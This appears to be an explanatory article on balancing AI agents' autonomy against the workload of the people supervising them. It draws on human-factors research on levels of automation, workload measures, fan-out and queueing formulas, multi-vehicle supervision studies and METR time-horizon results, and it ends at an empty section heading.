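# How much autonomy to give agents without overloading the people who supervise them

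## What is traded when an agent is given more autonomy?

An AI agent is a machine or software system that takes actions towards a goal somebody has given it. Its autonomy is how much it decides and does without a person's input. Since the 1970s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have asked how much of a task a machine should do when a person is still responsible for the result. They mostly studied undersea vehicles, aircraft, drones and missiles. In 2025 and 2026, the same question began to apply to ordinary office work, especially programming, because one person can now start several software agents and leave them running.

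Suppose a software engineer starts four coding agents in the morning. One renames a function throughout a large program, another looks for the cause of a login fault, a third writes tests, and the fourth moves customer records into a new database. If every agent has to stop for approval before each change to a file, the engineer will spend the morning answering questions and gain little from having four agents instead of one. Letting them all run without stopping frees the engineer for other work, but a wrong assumption about the customer records may then go unnoticed for hours. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a guide for programmers who work this way, Osmani (2026) describes the core question for any such task as "what level does this task deserve, and what verification makes that level defensible?"

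Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), industrial engineers at Tsinghua University, state the aim more generally in an experimental paper, *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*. Ideally, they write, designers would "maximize the agents' autonomy to expand human ability" without overloading the people involved.

### The aim as a constrained choice

In symbols, the aim looks like this:

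maximise *A*, subject to *W*(*A*) ≤ *C*

Here *A* is the agents' autonomy, *W* is the workload left to the person at that level of autonomy, and *C* is the largest workload the person can handle. Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention, memory and time. Overload occurs when *W* exceeds *C*, causing performance to fall.

The problem needs a second limit, on error, because a limit on workload alone can be met by giving the agents full autonomy and no way to ask questions. The workload would drop almost to nothing, even if the agents damaged the customer records. Xu and colleagues plainly did not intend this, since they were writing about agents that a person has to monitor. The second limit is *E*(*A*) ≤ *r*, where *E* is the expected harm from mistakes that nobody catches and *r* is the harm that the people responsible will accept. More checking lowers *E* but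 raises *W*. An engineer who gives the database agent more freedom saves the time spent on its questions, and then either spends some of that time checking its work or accepts more risk.

The other symbols need defining too. *W* must be measured for a particular person over a particular period. If the engineer glances at the four agents' changes and passes them on, the colleague who reviews the code, or whoever is on call that night, may have to do the work of understanding them. The period matters because averages can hide bursts of work. If someone sits idle for fifty minutes and then gets four urgent questions in ten, their average workload for the hour will look comfortable even if they were overloaded in those ten minutes.

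*C* is not constant either. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, object to systems that send risky cases to a human reviewer on the assumption that the reviewer always has the same capacity. Their example is a submarine technician who must review AI-generated security alerts alongside other duties. The technician has the least attention to spare when the boat is shallow, in heavy traffic and manoeuvring often, which is also when an intrusion would do the most damage. Conklin and colleagues propose estimating capacity from the boat's instrument readings, such as depth and the number of nearby vessels. They present this as a hypothesis and have not yet tested it on real crews.

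### Which autonomy?

*A* is the hardest symbol to define, and human factors researchers have been working on it the longest. They started with supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a machine carries out the task. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) adopts a definition in which the computer closes the control loop itself and the person programs it only intermittently. A coding agent that runs a test, reads the failure, edits the file and runs the test again fits that definition well. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a report prepared for Boeing, already noted that people increasingly had to manage several such processes at the same time.

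In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out a ladder of ten levels. In its usual modern wording it runs:

1. The machine offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
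7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

For a busy supervisor, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters more than it seems to, because an unanswered request stops the agent at level 5 but lets it go ahead at level 6. Any request an overloaded supervisor doesn't get to is then approved by default.

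The ladder gives one number for a whole task, but most tasks have parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level. The agent on the login fault might collect the error logs and work out the likely cause alone, then recommend a repair and wait. Another agent might need the engineer to point it to the right logs but apply its repair without asking. A single score could place the two agents at the same level, even though only the second agent's mistakes reach the running program. Later writers use the phrase "degree of automation" for the combination of how much of a task the machine performs and how late a stage it reaches.

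Parasuraman and colleagues also wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which the formula above does not account for. When agents write the code, the engineer has to specify it, read it and decide whether to trust it. That work has its own demands, so the engineer's workload does not simply fall by the amount the agents take over.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with the human factors researcher David Kaber, agreed with him that such schemes may describe real operators poorly in complex systems. The models rest on an account of human information processing, much of the evidence comes from constrained artificial tasks, and their predictions often fail to match what people observe in working plants. The levels and stages are therefore a good way to describe what an agent does, but a weaker basis for predicting how a given setting will affect the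 person supervising it.

### Five roles for the person

The most useful scheme for software agents classifies autonomy by the role left to the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which the developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes five user roles, ordered from least agent autonomy to most, and illustrates each with the same agent, the same tools and the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

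| The person's role | What happens to the request | How the person can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on demand and completes lines of code. | The person controls the whole workflow, and the agent carries out nothing unasked. |
| Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the person edits it. The agent reads reports while the person analyses data. | The person can change the agent's work directly or take it over at any time. |
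| Consultant | The agent leads. It asks which parts of the literature to explore further and has the person check its references. | The person comments, pauses the agent or requests changes, but may have no way to take over. |
| Approver | The agent asks only for logins, access keys and confirmation of a report format it has already picked. | The person approves, refuses or supplies what is missing. |
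| Observer | The agent delivers a finished report with analysis and charts. | The person can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

The rows for consultant and approver look similar and differ mostly in what the agent asks. The agent asks a consultant what the report should contain, but it tells an approver that it plans to write a bullet-point summary and asks for a yes. Approving takes a second and answering the open question may take ten minutes, but only the open question makes the person think about what they want.

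Nothing in the table depends on how capable the agent is, because Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a separate design decision. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action still has low autonomy. They also separate autonomy from the range of actions an agent can take. A program that can only use a calculator, but runs all day unsupervised, has high autonomy and little power to do anything. The engineer can therefore be an observer for the agent that writes tests and a collaborator for the one that moves customer records, even if both run on the same model.

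*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting an organisation's own agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' five roles and requires stricter controls as autonomy rises. Other scales are also in use, and their terms conflict. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, lists some scales that grade an agent by its task performance and others that grade it by the machine's role. On one of these, a "consultant" is an AI that contributes when a human calls on it, whereas Feng and colleagues' consultant is a human whom the AI calls on.

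Feng and colleagues place the most frequent and richest communication at the collaborator level, the second of the five. Moving up from operator may well mean more messages, so their account does not support reading the table as a scale of falling workload.

They also suggest a way to find out how much autonomy an agent can handle. An evaluator sets a pass mark *T* and runs the agent alone. If it fails, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on down the scale until it passes. The agent's level is the one with the least human involvement at which it passes. That level depends on *T*, since the same agent might need only an observer if four tasks in five must succeed, but a consultant if ninety-nine in a hundred must. Choosing *T* therefore amounts to choosing the acceptable risk *r*. The procedure measures how much involvement the agent needs, but how much a person can handle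 has to be measured separately.

### Too much, too little, and losing track

The same assignment can burden some people more than others. Hart distinguishes taskload, the amount of work a job imposes, from workload, how busy the person feels, and notes that someone who is easily overwhelmed may find a moderate taskload heavy. People can also reach their limit abruptly, partly because of how memory works. Citing psychological research, Conklin and colleagues put the capacity of working memory at around four items when a person cannot rehearse them, and say that exceeding it makes thinking collapse rather than slow down. Four agents, each with a half-finished problem, would already fill that capacity.

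Even below the limit, a supervisor needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The engineer who has it notices that the database agent has stopped, understands that it stopped because two tables conflict, and expects the test-writing agent to fail soon because it relies on those tables. A person is out of the loop when they have lost track of an automated process and so are slow or unable to take over. Xu and colleagues' questionnaire for participants divides this condition into four difficulties: keeping track of what the program is doing, finding the components needed to run it, knowing what effect its steps have, and knowing whether it is introducing deviations.

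A supervisor with a low workload can easily have poor awareness too. An engineer who has answered no questions for three hours is under no strain but may have no idea what state the database is in. Earlier designs had assigned each task to either the human or the machine, and this worry led researchers in the 1990s to study levels of automation in between. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes these intermediate levels as a way to keep the operator involved, and so to improve situation awareness and reduce out-of-the-loop problems.

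Supervisors can also be underloaded, meaning that so little is asked of them that their attention and readiness fall. Textbooks often draw performance as an upside-down U, poor when people have too little to do, best in the middle, and poor again when they have too much. The curve goes back to work on arousal that Robert Yerkes and John Dodson published in 1908, but Hart points out that the evidence for a steep drop comes only from high workloads. Hart tested low workloads by running long simulated missions in which one operator supervised several unmanned vehicles and had very little to do. The operators were distracted most of the time and their attention declined over the hours, but they did better on some measures and worse on others than people in an earlier study with a moderate workload. The best performers kept more of their attention on the mission. Designers should probably still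 treat underload as a risk, but the symmetrical curve is not a good reason to add work.

### Measuring workload

The most common way to measure workload is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance (where 100 means failure), effort and frustration. Suppose the engineer gives 70 for mental demand, 5 for physical demand, 60 for time pressure, 40 for performance, 65 for effort and 50 for frustration. Averaging the six ratings gives a score of about 48.

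The original method also weights the scales. The engineer compares the six scales in pairs, fifteen in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. If mental demand is picked five times, time pressure four, effort three, frustration two, performance once and physical demand never, the weighted score is (5×70 + 4×60 + 3×65 + 2×50 + 1×40) ÷ 15, or about 62. The unweighted score for the same morning was 48. This difference alone makes scores from different studies hard to compare, and Xu and colleagues, for example, do not say which version they used.

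The scale also has no point that marks overload. When Xu and colleagues' participants watched two agents at once instead of one, their average score rose from about 40 to about 48. The rise shows that the job became more demanding, but a questionnaire cannot show whether it demanded more than people could handle, because someone who is working hard and doing well may also score high. Answering that question requires a measure of performance, and the experiment did not record how accurately participants worked.

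Ratings of this kind are also weak on timing. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) notes that they necessarily cover a whole session. Ten frantic minutes in a calm afternoon therefore don't show up.

Researchers can measure an operator's spare attention during the work by adding a secondary task, a small extra job that the operator will neglect when the main work takes up most of their attention. Cummings did this in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, using a chat window to ask operators questions during a simulation of the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk missile. Navy ships already used chat, so the questions looked like part of the job. However, the extra task itself takes attention. Slow replies are also ambiguous, because the operator may have no capacity to spare or may have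 sensibly decided to deal with the missiles first.

Measuring physiological signs avoids the interruption. Brain activity, heart rate and eye movements change with mental effort, and Conklin and colleagues cite laboratory accuracy above 90% for estimates that combine several of them. That accuracy depends on body-worn sensors and eye trackers, which they consider too invasive and fragile for a submarine. People in most offices would presumably object to them too. Heart rate can also rise for reasons unrelated to work.

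Utilisation, the share of working time a person spends busy with the agents, is the measure engineers like best because they can calculate it from a log. If seven requests arrive in an hour and each takes six minutes, the engineer is busy for 42 minutes, or 70% of the time. In *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) used utilisation as a proxy for moment-to-moment workload. In their experiment with 74 people, higher utilisation was associated with longer waits for vehicles that needed the operator's attention, and a computer model reproduced the results more accurately when it included this relation.

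Utilisation measures only the time a supervisor spends on tasks, so six minutes approving a renamed function count the same as six minutes deciding whether to delete customer records. It also omits time spent worrying about the database without visibly working. Utilisation can also overstate demand, because some of the logged activity is work that people have found for themselves. Hart's operators had differing but always small amounts of required work, yet they drifted towards a similar level of busyness, well above what the mission needed.

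### The 70% rule

A common rule of thumb is that performance falls once utilisation passes about 70%. Lee and colleagues trace it to a 1978 study by Schmidt, who modelled the air traffic controller as a server in a queue and found that delays grew rapidly as utilisation rose from 65% to 75%. In a 2007 study by Cummings and Guerlain, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight, and three measures of performance and situation awareness all dropped significantly with 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain considered 70% a valid threshold for predicting such a decline and thought it might prove general enough to help decide staffing. A 2010 experiment with drones found the same effect.

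Queueing theory explains part of this. In the simplest textbook queue, with one server and requests that arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait before service is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average length of a request, where *u* is utilisation. For six-minute requests, that comes to:

| Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes |
| 65% | 11 minutes |
| 75% | 18 minutes |
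| 90% | 54 minutes |

The curve steepens continuously, with no abrupt change at 70%. There is a threshold only once someone decides how long an aircraft, a missile or a stalled coding agent can be left waiting.

An operator who averages 70% utilisation over twenty minutes might work for fourteen minutes and rest for six, or alternate shorter periods of work and rest in the same proportion. Lee and colleagues wanted to look beyond this average. They had 28 students direct simulated aircraft in stretches of work separated by breaks of roughly 8 to 30 seconds, arranged so that utilisation rose within each stretch and always ended at 90%. Errors increased roughly linearly with utilisation. By their fitted equation, the chance of an error was about 28% at one-third utilisation, 33% at 70% and 36% at 90%. They found no sign that the effect carried over from one stretch to the next.

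That is weak evidence against a sudden decline at 70%, because a straight line fitted to scattered data can hide a bend. Every sequence also averaged 90%, so the experiment could not compare a person who works at 60% all session with one who works at 80%, which is the comparison a manager would want.

The larger doubt is whether a finding from control rooms applies to offices. The operators handled brief, frequent events that could not wait. The engineer gets fewer requests, and they vary much more in length. One may take twenty seconds and the next an hour, and that variation lengthens the average wait even when utilisation stays the same. On the other hand, many of these requests can wait until after lunch, and the only consequence is an idle agent. It is therefore reasonable to start looking for delays and missed errors at 70% utilisation, but the figure is a poor one to write into a staffing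 plan.

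## How many agents can one person supervise?

Utilisation describes how busy a supervisor is with the agents already running. Predicting how many agents would fill the supervisor's time requires two more quantities. Neglect time is how long an agent can work acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is how long a person must attend to the agent before it can work alone again. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) combined the two into fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working at once.

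### The basic formula

Suppose a coding agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the engineer's time, to read what it has done, answer its question and set the next step. One cycle lasts 25 minutes and occupies the engineer for 5 of them, or 20% of the time. Five such agents fill the engineer's day completely. With *NT* for neglect time and *IT* for interaction time:

fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) ÷ *IT* = *NT* ÷ *IT* + 1 = 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5

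Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the "plus one" in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. If a robot can run alone for 20 minutes and each interaction takes 5 minutes, the person has time to interact with four other robots while the first one runs, which makes five robots in total.

This is an upper limit, and it applies to identical robots that work independently of each other. The engineer's four agents are not identical, so Crandall and colleagues' test for mixed teams fits them better. A team is feasible only if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to interact with all the others. Here are some invented figures, in minutes:

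| Agent | Neglect time | Interaction time | Time the other three need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming a function | 40 | 2 | 18 |
| Finding the login fault | 15 | 8 | 12 |
| Writing tests | 30 | 4 | 16 |
| Moving customer records | 10 | 6 | 14 |

The average neglect time is about 24 minutes and the average interaction time is 5, which gives a fan-out of nearly 6. But the engineer can't supervise all four agents, because the one moving customer records can run alone for only 10 minutes and the other three need 14 minutes of attention. If the engineer leaves the tests until later, the other two need exactly 10 minutes, which is just manageable. One agent that needs frequent attention can limit how many agents a person can supervise, and the averages don't show this.

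Neglect time also depends on what counts as acceptable work. Olsen and Goodrich plot how a robot's performance falls as the time since anyone last attended to it grows. Neglect time ends when performance drops to a minimum that someone has chosen. The database agent may keep moving records for hours, but if the company cannot tolerate a single wrong record, the agent's neglect time ends at the first mistake. The fan-out of 5 therefore depends on a decision about how much risk is acceptable.

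People also step in before they have to. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a user. They put a simulated robot in a random place with a random goal and timed it until it got stuck. These times were much longer than those in actual use, where users redirected a robot early when they noticed it heading for a dead end, or gave it a nearer goal when they did not trust it with a distant one. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to measuring activity time, which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command.

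### When better agents raise the limit

If the coding agent can run for 40 minutes instead of 20 and still needs 5 minutes of attention, fan-out rises from 5 to 9. If it runs for 40 minutes but then needs 10 minutes of attention, fan-out stays at 5 (40 ÷ 10 + 1). More autonomy raises fan-out only if neglect time grows by a larger percentage than interaction time.

Interaction time is likely to grow as well. After 40 minutes, the engineer has more changes to read, and the agent's remaining questions are likely to be harder because it has already settled the easy ones. Olsen and Goodrich warn that the two times are not independent. For example, a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic might run alone for a long time, but writing those instructions could take so much effort that the robot would need more of its user's attention overall. A programmer who spends an hour writing a specification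 for a twenty-minute run has the same problem.

Interaction time also tends to rise with the number of agents. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, working out its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as commands. The first two get harder as the group grows. They suspect that working out each robot's situation limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. If every additional agent adds half a minute to each interaction in the 20-and-5-minute example, the limit falls from 5 agents to about 4.

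Olsen and Wood tested the formula by varying the robots' capabilities while keeping the controls the same. Eight people raced to find ten targets in a simulated maze, each with 18 robots available. They directed a robot by dragging a marker to its destination. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle, a second kind bounced off obstacles and kept trying, and the most capable planned a path around obstacles within sensor range. Fan-out was the average number of robots making progress at any moment.

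| Robot | Fan-out, many obstacles | Fan-out, fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off them | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The effort per interaction, which Olsen and Wood calculated from activity time and fan-out, did not differ significantly between the three kinds of robot. Better robots ran for longer between interactions, and nearly all of that improvement went into higher fan-out. But the task was unusually favourable, because the simulated robots never crashed and anyone could see whether a robot had reached its target. With a coding agent, somebody has to read the work to know whether it is right.

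The formula also had limits within the maze. When Olsen and Wood shrank the display so people had to scroll, effort rose by about a quarter for the two better kinds of robot and by nearly half for the simplest. Users of the simplest robots could keep barely one going and spent their time entering commands rather than planning.

The same experimenters found that making robots faster reduced fan-out. For the bouncing robots, it fell from 4.4 at the lowest speed to 1.6 at five times that speed, because a faster robot reaches its next obstacle sooner. This matters for software agents, which are also getting faster. If the coding agent did its 20 minutes of work in 5 minutes, fan-out would drop from 5 to 2, but the two fast agents would produce as much as five slow ones. In both cases the engineer can complete twelve 5-minute interactions an hour, and each interaction sets off the same amount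 of work.

Fan-out is therefore a poor target to maximise. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer could raise a robot's neglect time just by slowing the robot down. Once the person's time is the bottleneck, the important measure is how much sound work each minute of their attention produces.

### Agents that wait

The basic formula assumes that the person attends to each agent the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time, *WT*, to the time each interaction takes:

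fan-out = *NT* ÷ (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

If each coding agent waits an average of 3 minutes before the engineer gets to it, the limit falls from 5 to 20 ÷ (5 + 3) + 1, or 3.5.

Cummings and Mitchell measured such waits in a simulation of four unmanned aircraft attacking air defences. The aircraft flew themselves, and the operator changed their routes and schedules when something unexpected happened. Twelve people took part, three at each of four levels of computer support. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with thirteen.

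The longest waits came from problems the operator hadn't noticed, such as an aircraft circling because the operator had forgotten to arm and fire its weapon. These waits averaged 264 seconds. Solving a problem once the operator had selected the aircraft took about 82 seconds, and waiting in line behind another aircraft took 35. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

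Including the waits reduced the predicted number of aircraft per operator by 36% to 67% in the harder session, depending on the computer support. The 36% reduction came with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. The worst result came from a version that highlighted future periods of heavy work and recommended schedule changes to relieve them. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell judged that they were not effectively controlling even the four they had.

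Three people per version is too few to rank the designs with any confidence, and Cummings and Mitchell advise against generalising from the numbers. The split between kinds of waiting is more useful. A coding agent that stops and sends a notification should rarely go unnoticed for long, so software can remove much of the largest delay, but only when the agent recognises that it has a problem. An agent that misreads the customer records and carries on sends no notification, and it keeps making mistakes until somebody notices.

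### The person as a queue

Waiting time also varies, rather than staying at 3 minutes. It grows with the number of agents, because they sometimes need help at the same time and the person can help only one of them. Engineers have long studied this as the machine repair problem, in which one mechanic looks after several machines that break down at random.

The calculation below is an illustration, not a result from the experiments. Runs still average 20 minutes and interactions 5 minutes, but both vary randomly, following an exponential distribution (many are short and a few are long). The agents are alike and independent, and the engineer attends to them in the order they stop.

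The working for four agents starts with the ratio of interaction time to neglect time, 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25. Give the state in which no agent needs attention a weight of 1. The weight for each further agent needing attention is the previous weight, times the number of agents that were still running, times 0.25:

- one agent: 1 × 4 × 0.25 = 1
- two agents: 1 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.75
- three agents: 0.75 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.375
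- four agents: 0.375 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.094

The five weights add up to 3.219. The engineer is free only when no agent needs attention, which happens 1 ÷ 3.219, or 31%, of the time, and is busy for the other 69%. That is about 41 minutes in the hour, enough for 8.3 interactions. Each starts a run of 20 minutes on average, which makes 165 minutes of agent work per hour, or 2.8 agents running at any moment. The same steps for other numbers give:

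| Agents started | Engineer busy | Agents running, on average | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 2.2 | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 69% | 2.8 | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 80% | 3.2 | 6 minutes |
| 7 | 94% | 3.7 | 12 minutes |

With perfectly regular timing, five agents would keep the engineer busy all the time, with four running and one receiving attention. With random timing, the engineer is free a fifth of the time, but an average of one agent is waiting in line, because the free time comes only when all five agents are running. Adding agents reduces the free time, but each one raises the average number running by less than the one before. The fourth agent raises it by more than half an agent, about as much as the sixth and seventh combined. The average can't exceed four, however many agents are added, because the engineer can handle only twelve interactions an hour, which start 240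 minutes of work.

With four agents, the engineer is busy just under 70% of the time, which is within the rule of thumb. Since a stalled coding agent does little harm, an engineer who cares only about output might reasonably start seven. But that engineer would be busy 94% of the time, leaving less than four minutes an hour to consider whether the agents are working on the right things.

If both times double, to 40 and 10 minutes, the first two results in each row stay the same and every wait doubles. With five agents, the average wait becomes about 12 minutes. Lengthening runs therefore doesn't raise the limit if reviews lengthen in proportion, and it makes the delays longer.

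Real work doesn't fit these assumptions exactly, so waits can be longer or shorter than calculated. A broken test server can stop every agent at once, which produces a longer queue than independent stops would. The calculation also ignores the effort of switching between problems and any other work the engineer has. But an engineer can shorten the average wait by first helping whichever agent needs only a quick answer.

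### What operators of several vehicles managed

Experiments on controlling several vehicles have produced limits anywhere from 1 to 12. To find out why they differ so much, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared nine results, eight from unmanned vehicles and one from air traffic control. They divided the work into keeping the vehicle stable, choosing its route, and running the mission, such as picking targets. The machine handled stability in every case. The other two jobs varied:

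| Route | Mission | Most vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 1 |
| Machine proposes, person approves | Person | 2 |
| Person | Machine proposes, person approves | 2 |
| Machine proposes, person approves or can veto | Machine offers one or more options, person decides | 4 to 5 |
| Machine | Machine proposes, person approves or can veto | 8 |
| Machine | Machine proposes, person approves | 12 |
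| Machine acts unless the controller vetoes | None (air traffic control) | 11 |

When the supervisor still has a say in both the route and the mission, the studies generally find that one person can supervise four or five vehicles. Figures of eight or more appear only where the vehicle can set the route itself. This fits the fan-out formula, since such a vehicle needs the supervisor's attention less often.

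The highest figure, 12 vehicles, needs some care because it comes from Cummings and Guerlain's experiment with Tomahawk missiles, in which performance dropped when operators had 16. Operators have few decisions to make about each missile, because it flies fast and in one direction, with little time or fuel for changes of plan. The figure of 8 also comes from a study of munitions, which assumed that they could coordinate among themselves in ways that no fielded system could at the time.

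All the vehicle studies used simulations, and nearly all used only one kind of vehicle. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the levels of automation afterwards, and the studies had not been designed to compare those levels. An expert observer generally judged whether performance was acceptable, so "can control" meant different things in different studies. In one of the studies behind the figure of four, operators were tested with groups of four, six and eight combat aircraft. They got used to accepting the machine's proposals, which were usually right, and they attacked more non-targets when there was more automation. The number of vehicles a person appears able to control can therefore rise partly because the person has stopped checking the machine's proposals.

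More automation did not always help, either. In another of the studies with up to four vehicles, operators performed better and understood the situation better when they had to approve each of the machine's proposals than when it acted unless they objected.

A person may get better results supervising fewer vehicles than the most they can manage. One model in the review accounted for fuel, missed targets and delays from slow human decisions. It predicted the best results with two to four combat aircraft and much worse performance beyond about five.

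Like the 70% rule, these limits come from control-room tasks and do not carry over directly to coding agents. Control-room conditions are closer to those of the military agents in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026). Drawing on research into remote supervision, the paper reports that the time available to intervene is one of the strongest predictors of how well an operator takes over, and often matters more than experience. In one of its invented scenarios, a system continuously reassigns tasks as military units change status, so its output determines how much each officer has to monitor. Nobody sets the number of items per officer, and it is highest when officers have the least time.

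### Two agents instead of one

In the vehicle experiments, the amount of work changed with the number of vehicles. Xu and colleagues kept the total work the same in the first of their two experiments to see the effect of supervising agents simultaneously. Twelve undergraduates worked with two kinds of agent. One recommended which unmanned vehicle to send on a task, and the participant checked the recommendation against late information that sometimes changed the answer. The other kept a ship on its planned path while the participant watched four readings and decided whether to leave the agent alone, watch more closely or take over.

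Every participant worked under four conditions, each with eight vehicle tasks and eight ship tasks. They handled either one agent at a time or two at once, and the agents they dealt with together or in succession were either of the same kind or of different kinds. After each condition they filled in questionnaires on workload (the NASA-TLX), situation awareness and being out of the loop. The average scores were:

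| Condition | Workload | Situation awareness | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, same kind | 38.6 | 24.7 | 12.3 |
| One at a time, different kinds | 41.0 | 25.3 | 13.0 |
| Two at once, same kind | 46.8 | 18.2 | 15.9 |
| Two at once, different kinds | 49.8 | 15.1 | 15.9 |

Watching two agents at once instead of one raised workload by about 8.5 points on average and lowered situation awareness from 25.0 to 16.6. Mixing the two kinds of agent raised workload less, from 42.7 to 45.4, and significantly reduced situation awareness only when people watched two agents at once. This agrees with Olsen and Goodrich's expectation that a person who switches between different robots must also switch between different ideas of what a robot can do.

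The large drop in situation awareness partly repeats the workload result. The questionnaire covers the demands on a person's attention, the attention they have to give, and their understanding of the situation. The usual scoring subtracts the demands, so a busier task can lower the score even if the person understands the situation as well as before. Xu and colleagues also don't report how long each condition took. If two agents at once got through the same tasks in less time, some of the extra workload came from the faster pace rather than from divided attention. A real supervisor of several agents would face that pace too.

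The experiment suggests that the same work feels harder when it comes from two agents at once. It does not show that two agents are too many, because there is no record of accuracy. It also does not test Xu and colleagues' aim of giving agents as much autonomy as possible, because the agents' autonomy stayed the same throughout.

### What has happened to neglect time?

The robots in these studies could do very little on their own compared with a software agent in late 2026, so the old limits might seem out of date. The most widely used evidence of agents' progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes half the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the measure. On mostly software tasks, the time horizon was about one hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)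 put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures each task by how long a skilled human takes to do it, so the 27 hours can't be used as an agent's neglect time. Doing so, with 5 minutes per interaction, would give a meaningless fan-out of 325. The paper explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent five times as fast would finish a 27-hour task in under five and a half hours. As with the faster robots in the maze, a faster agent gets more done but shortens the time before the person has to return.

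The success rate is a second problem, because an engineer who hands over tasks at the limit of the time horizon should expect half of them to fail. Most of the work that people want to delegate needs a higher success rate. However, failures are not spread evenly across tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model with a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor who learns to tell these groups apart can leave the agent alone on the tasks it always completes and avoid giving it the ones it always fails. This should save far more attention than treating every task as equally likely to fail.

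METR's tasks are also self-contained and well specified, and a program can score the results. Agents do worse on messier work, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. METR bases its task times on people who, like new hires, have little background in the project, so a "two-hour task" may take an experienced team member much less time.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single figure. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as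 people usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Neglect time has therefore very probably grown, at least for programming tasks with a clear test of success. The size of the increase is unknown, and fan-out also depends on interaction time, which a time horizon doesn't measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, comes closer to measuring attention. It randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active human time to make a program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 of those hours to match what others achieved with Opus 4.6 in all eight.

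That was a single task, and a stopwatch could show whether the work had succeeded. Other work can't be checked so quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff had to examine the designs to judge them, and considered none of them useful. When a result can only be judged by reading it carefully, an agent that works alone for longer gives its supervisor more to read, and interaction time can grow as fast as neglect time.

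## Does a more autonomous agent leave the person with less to do?

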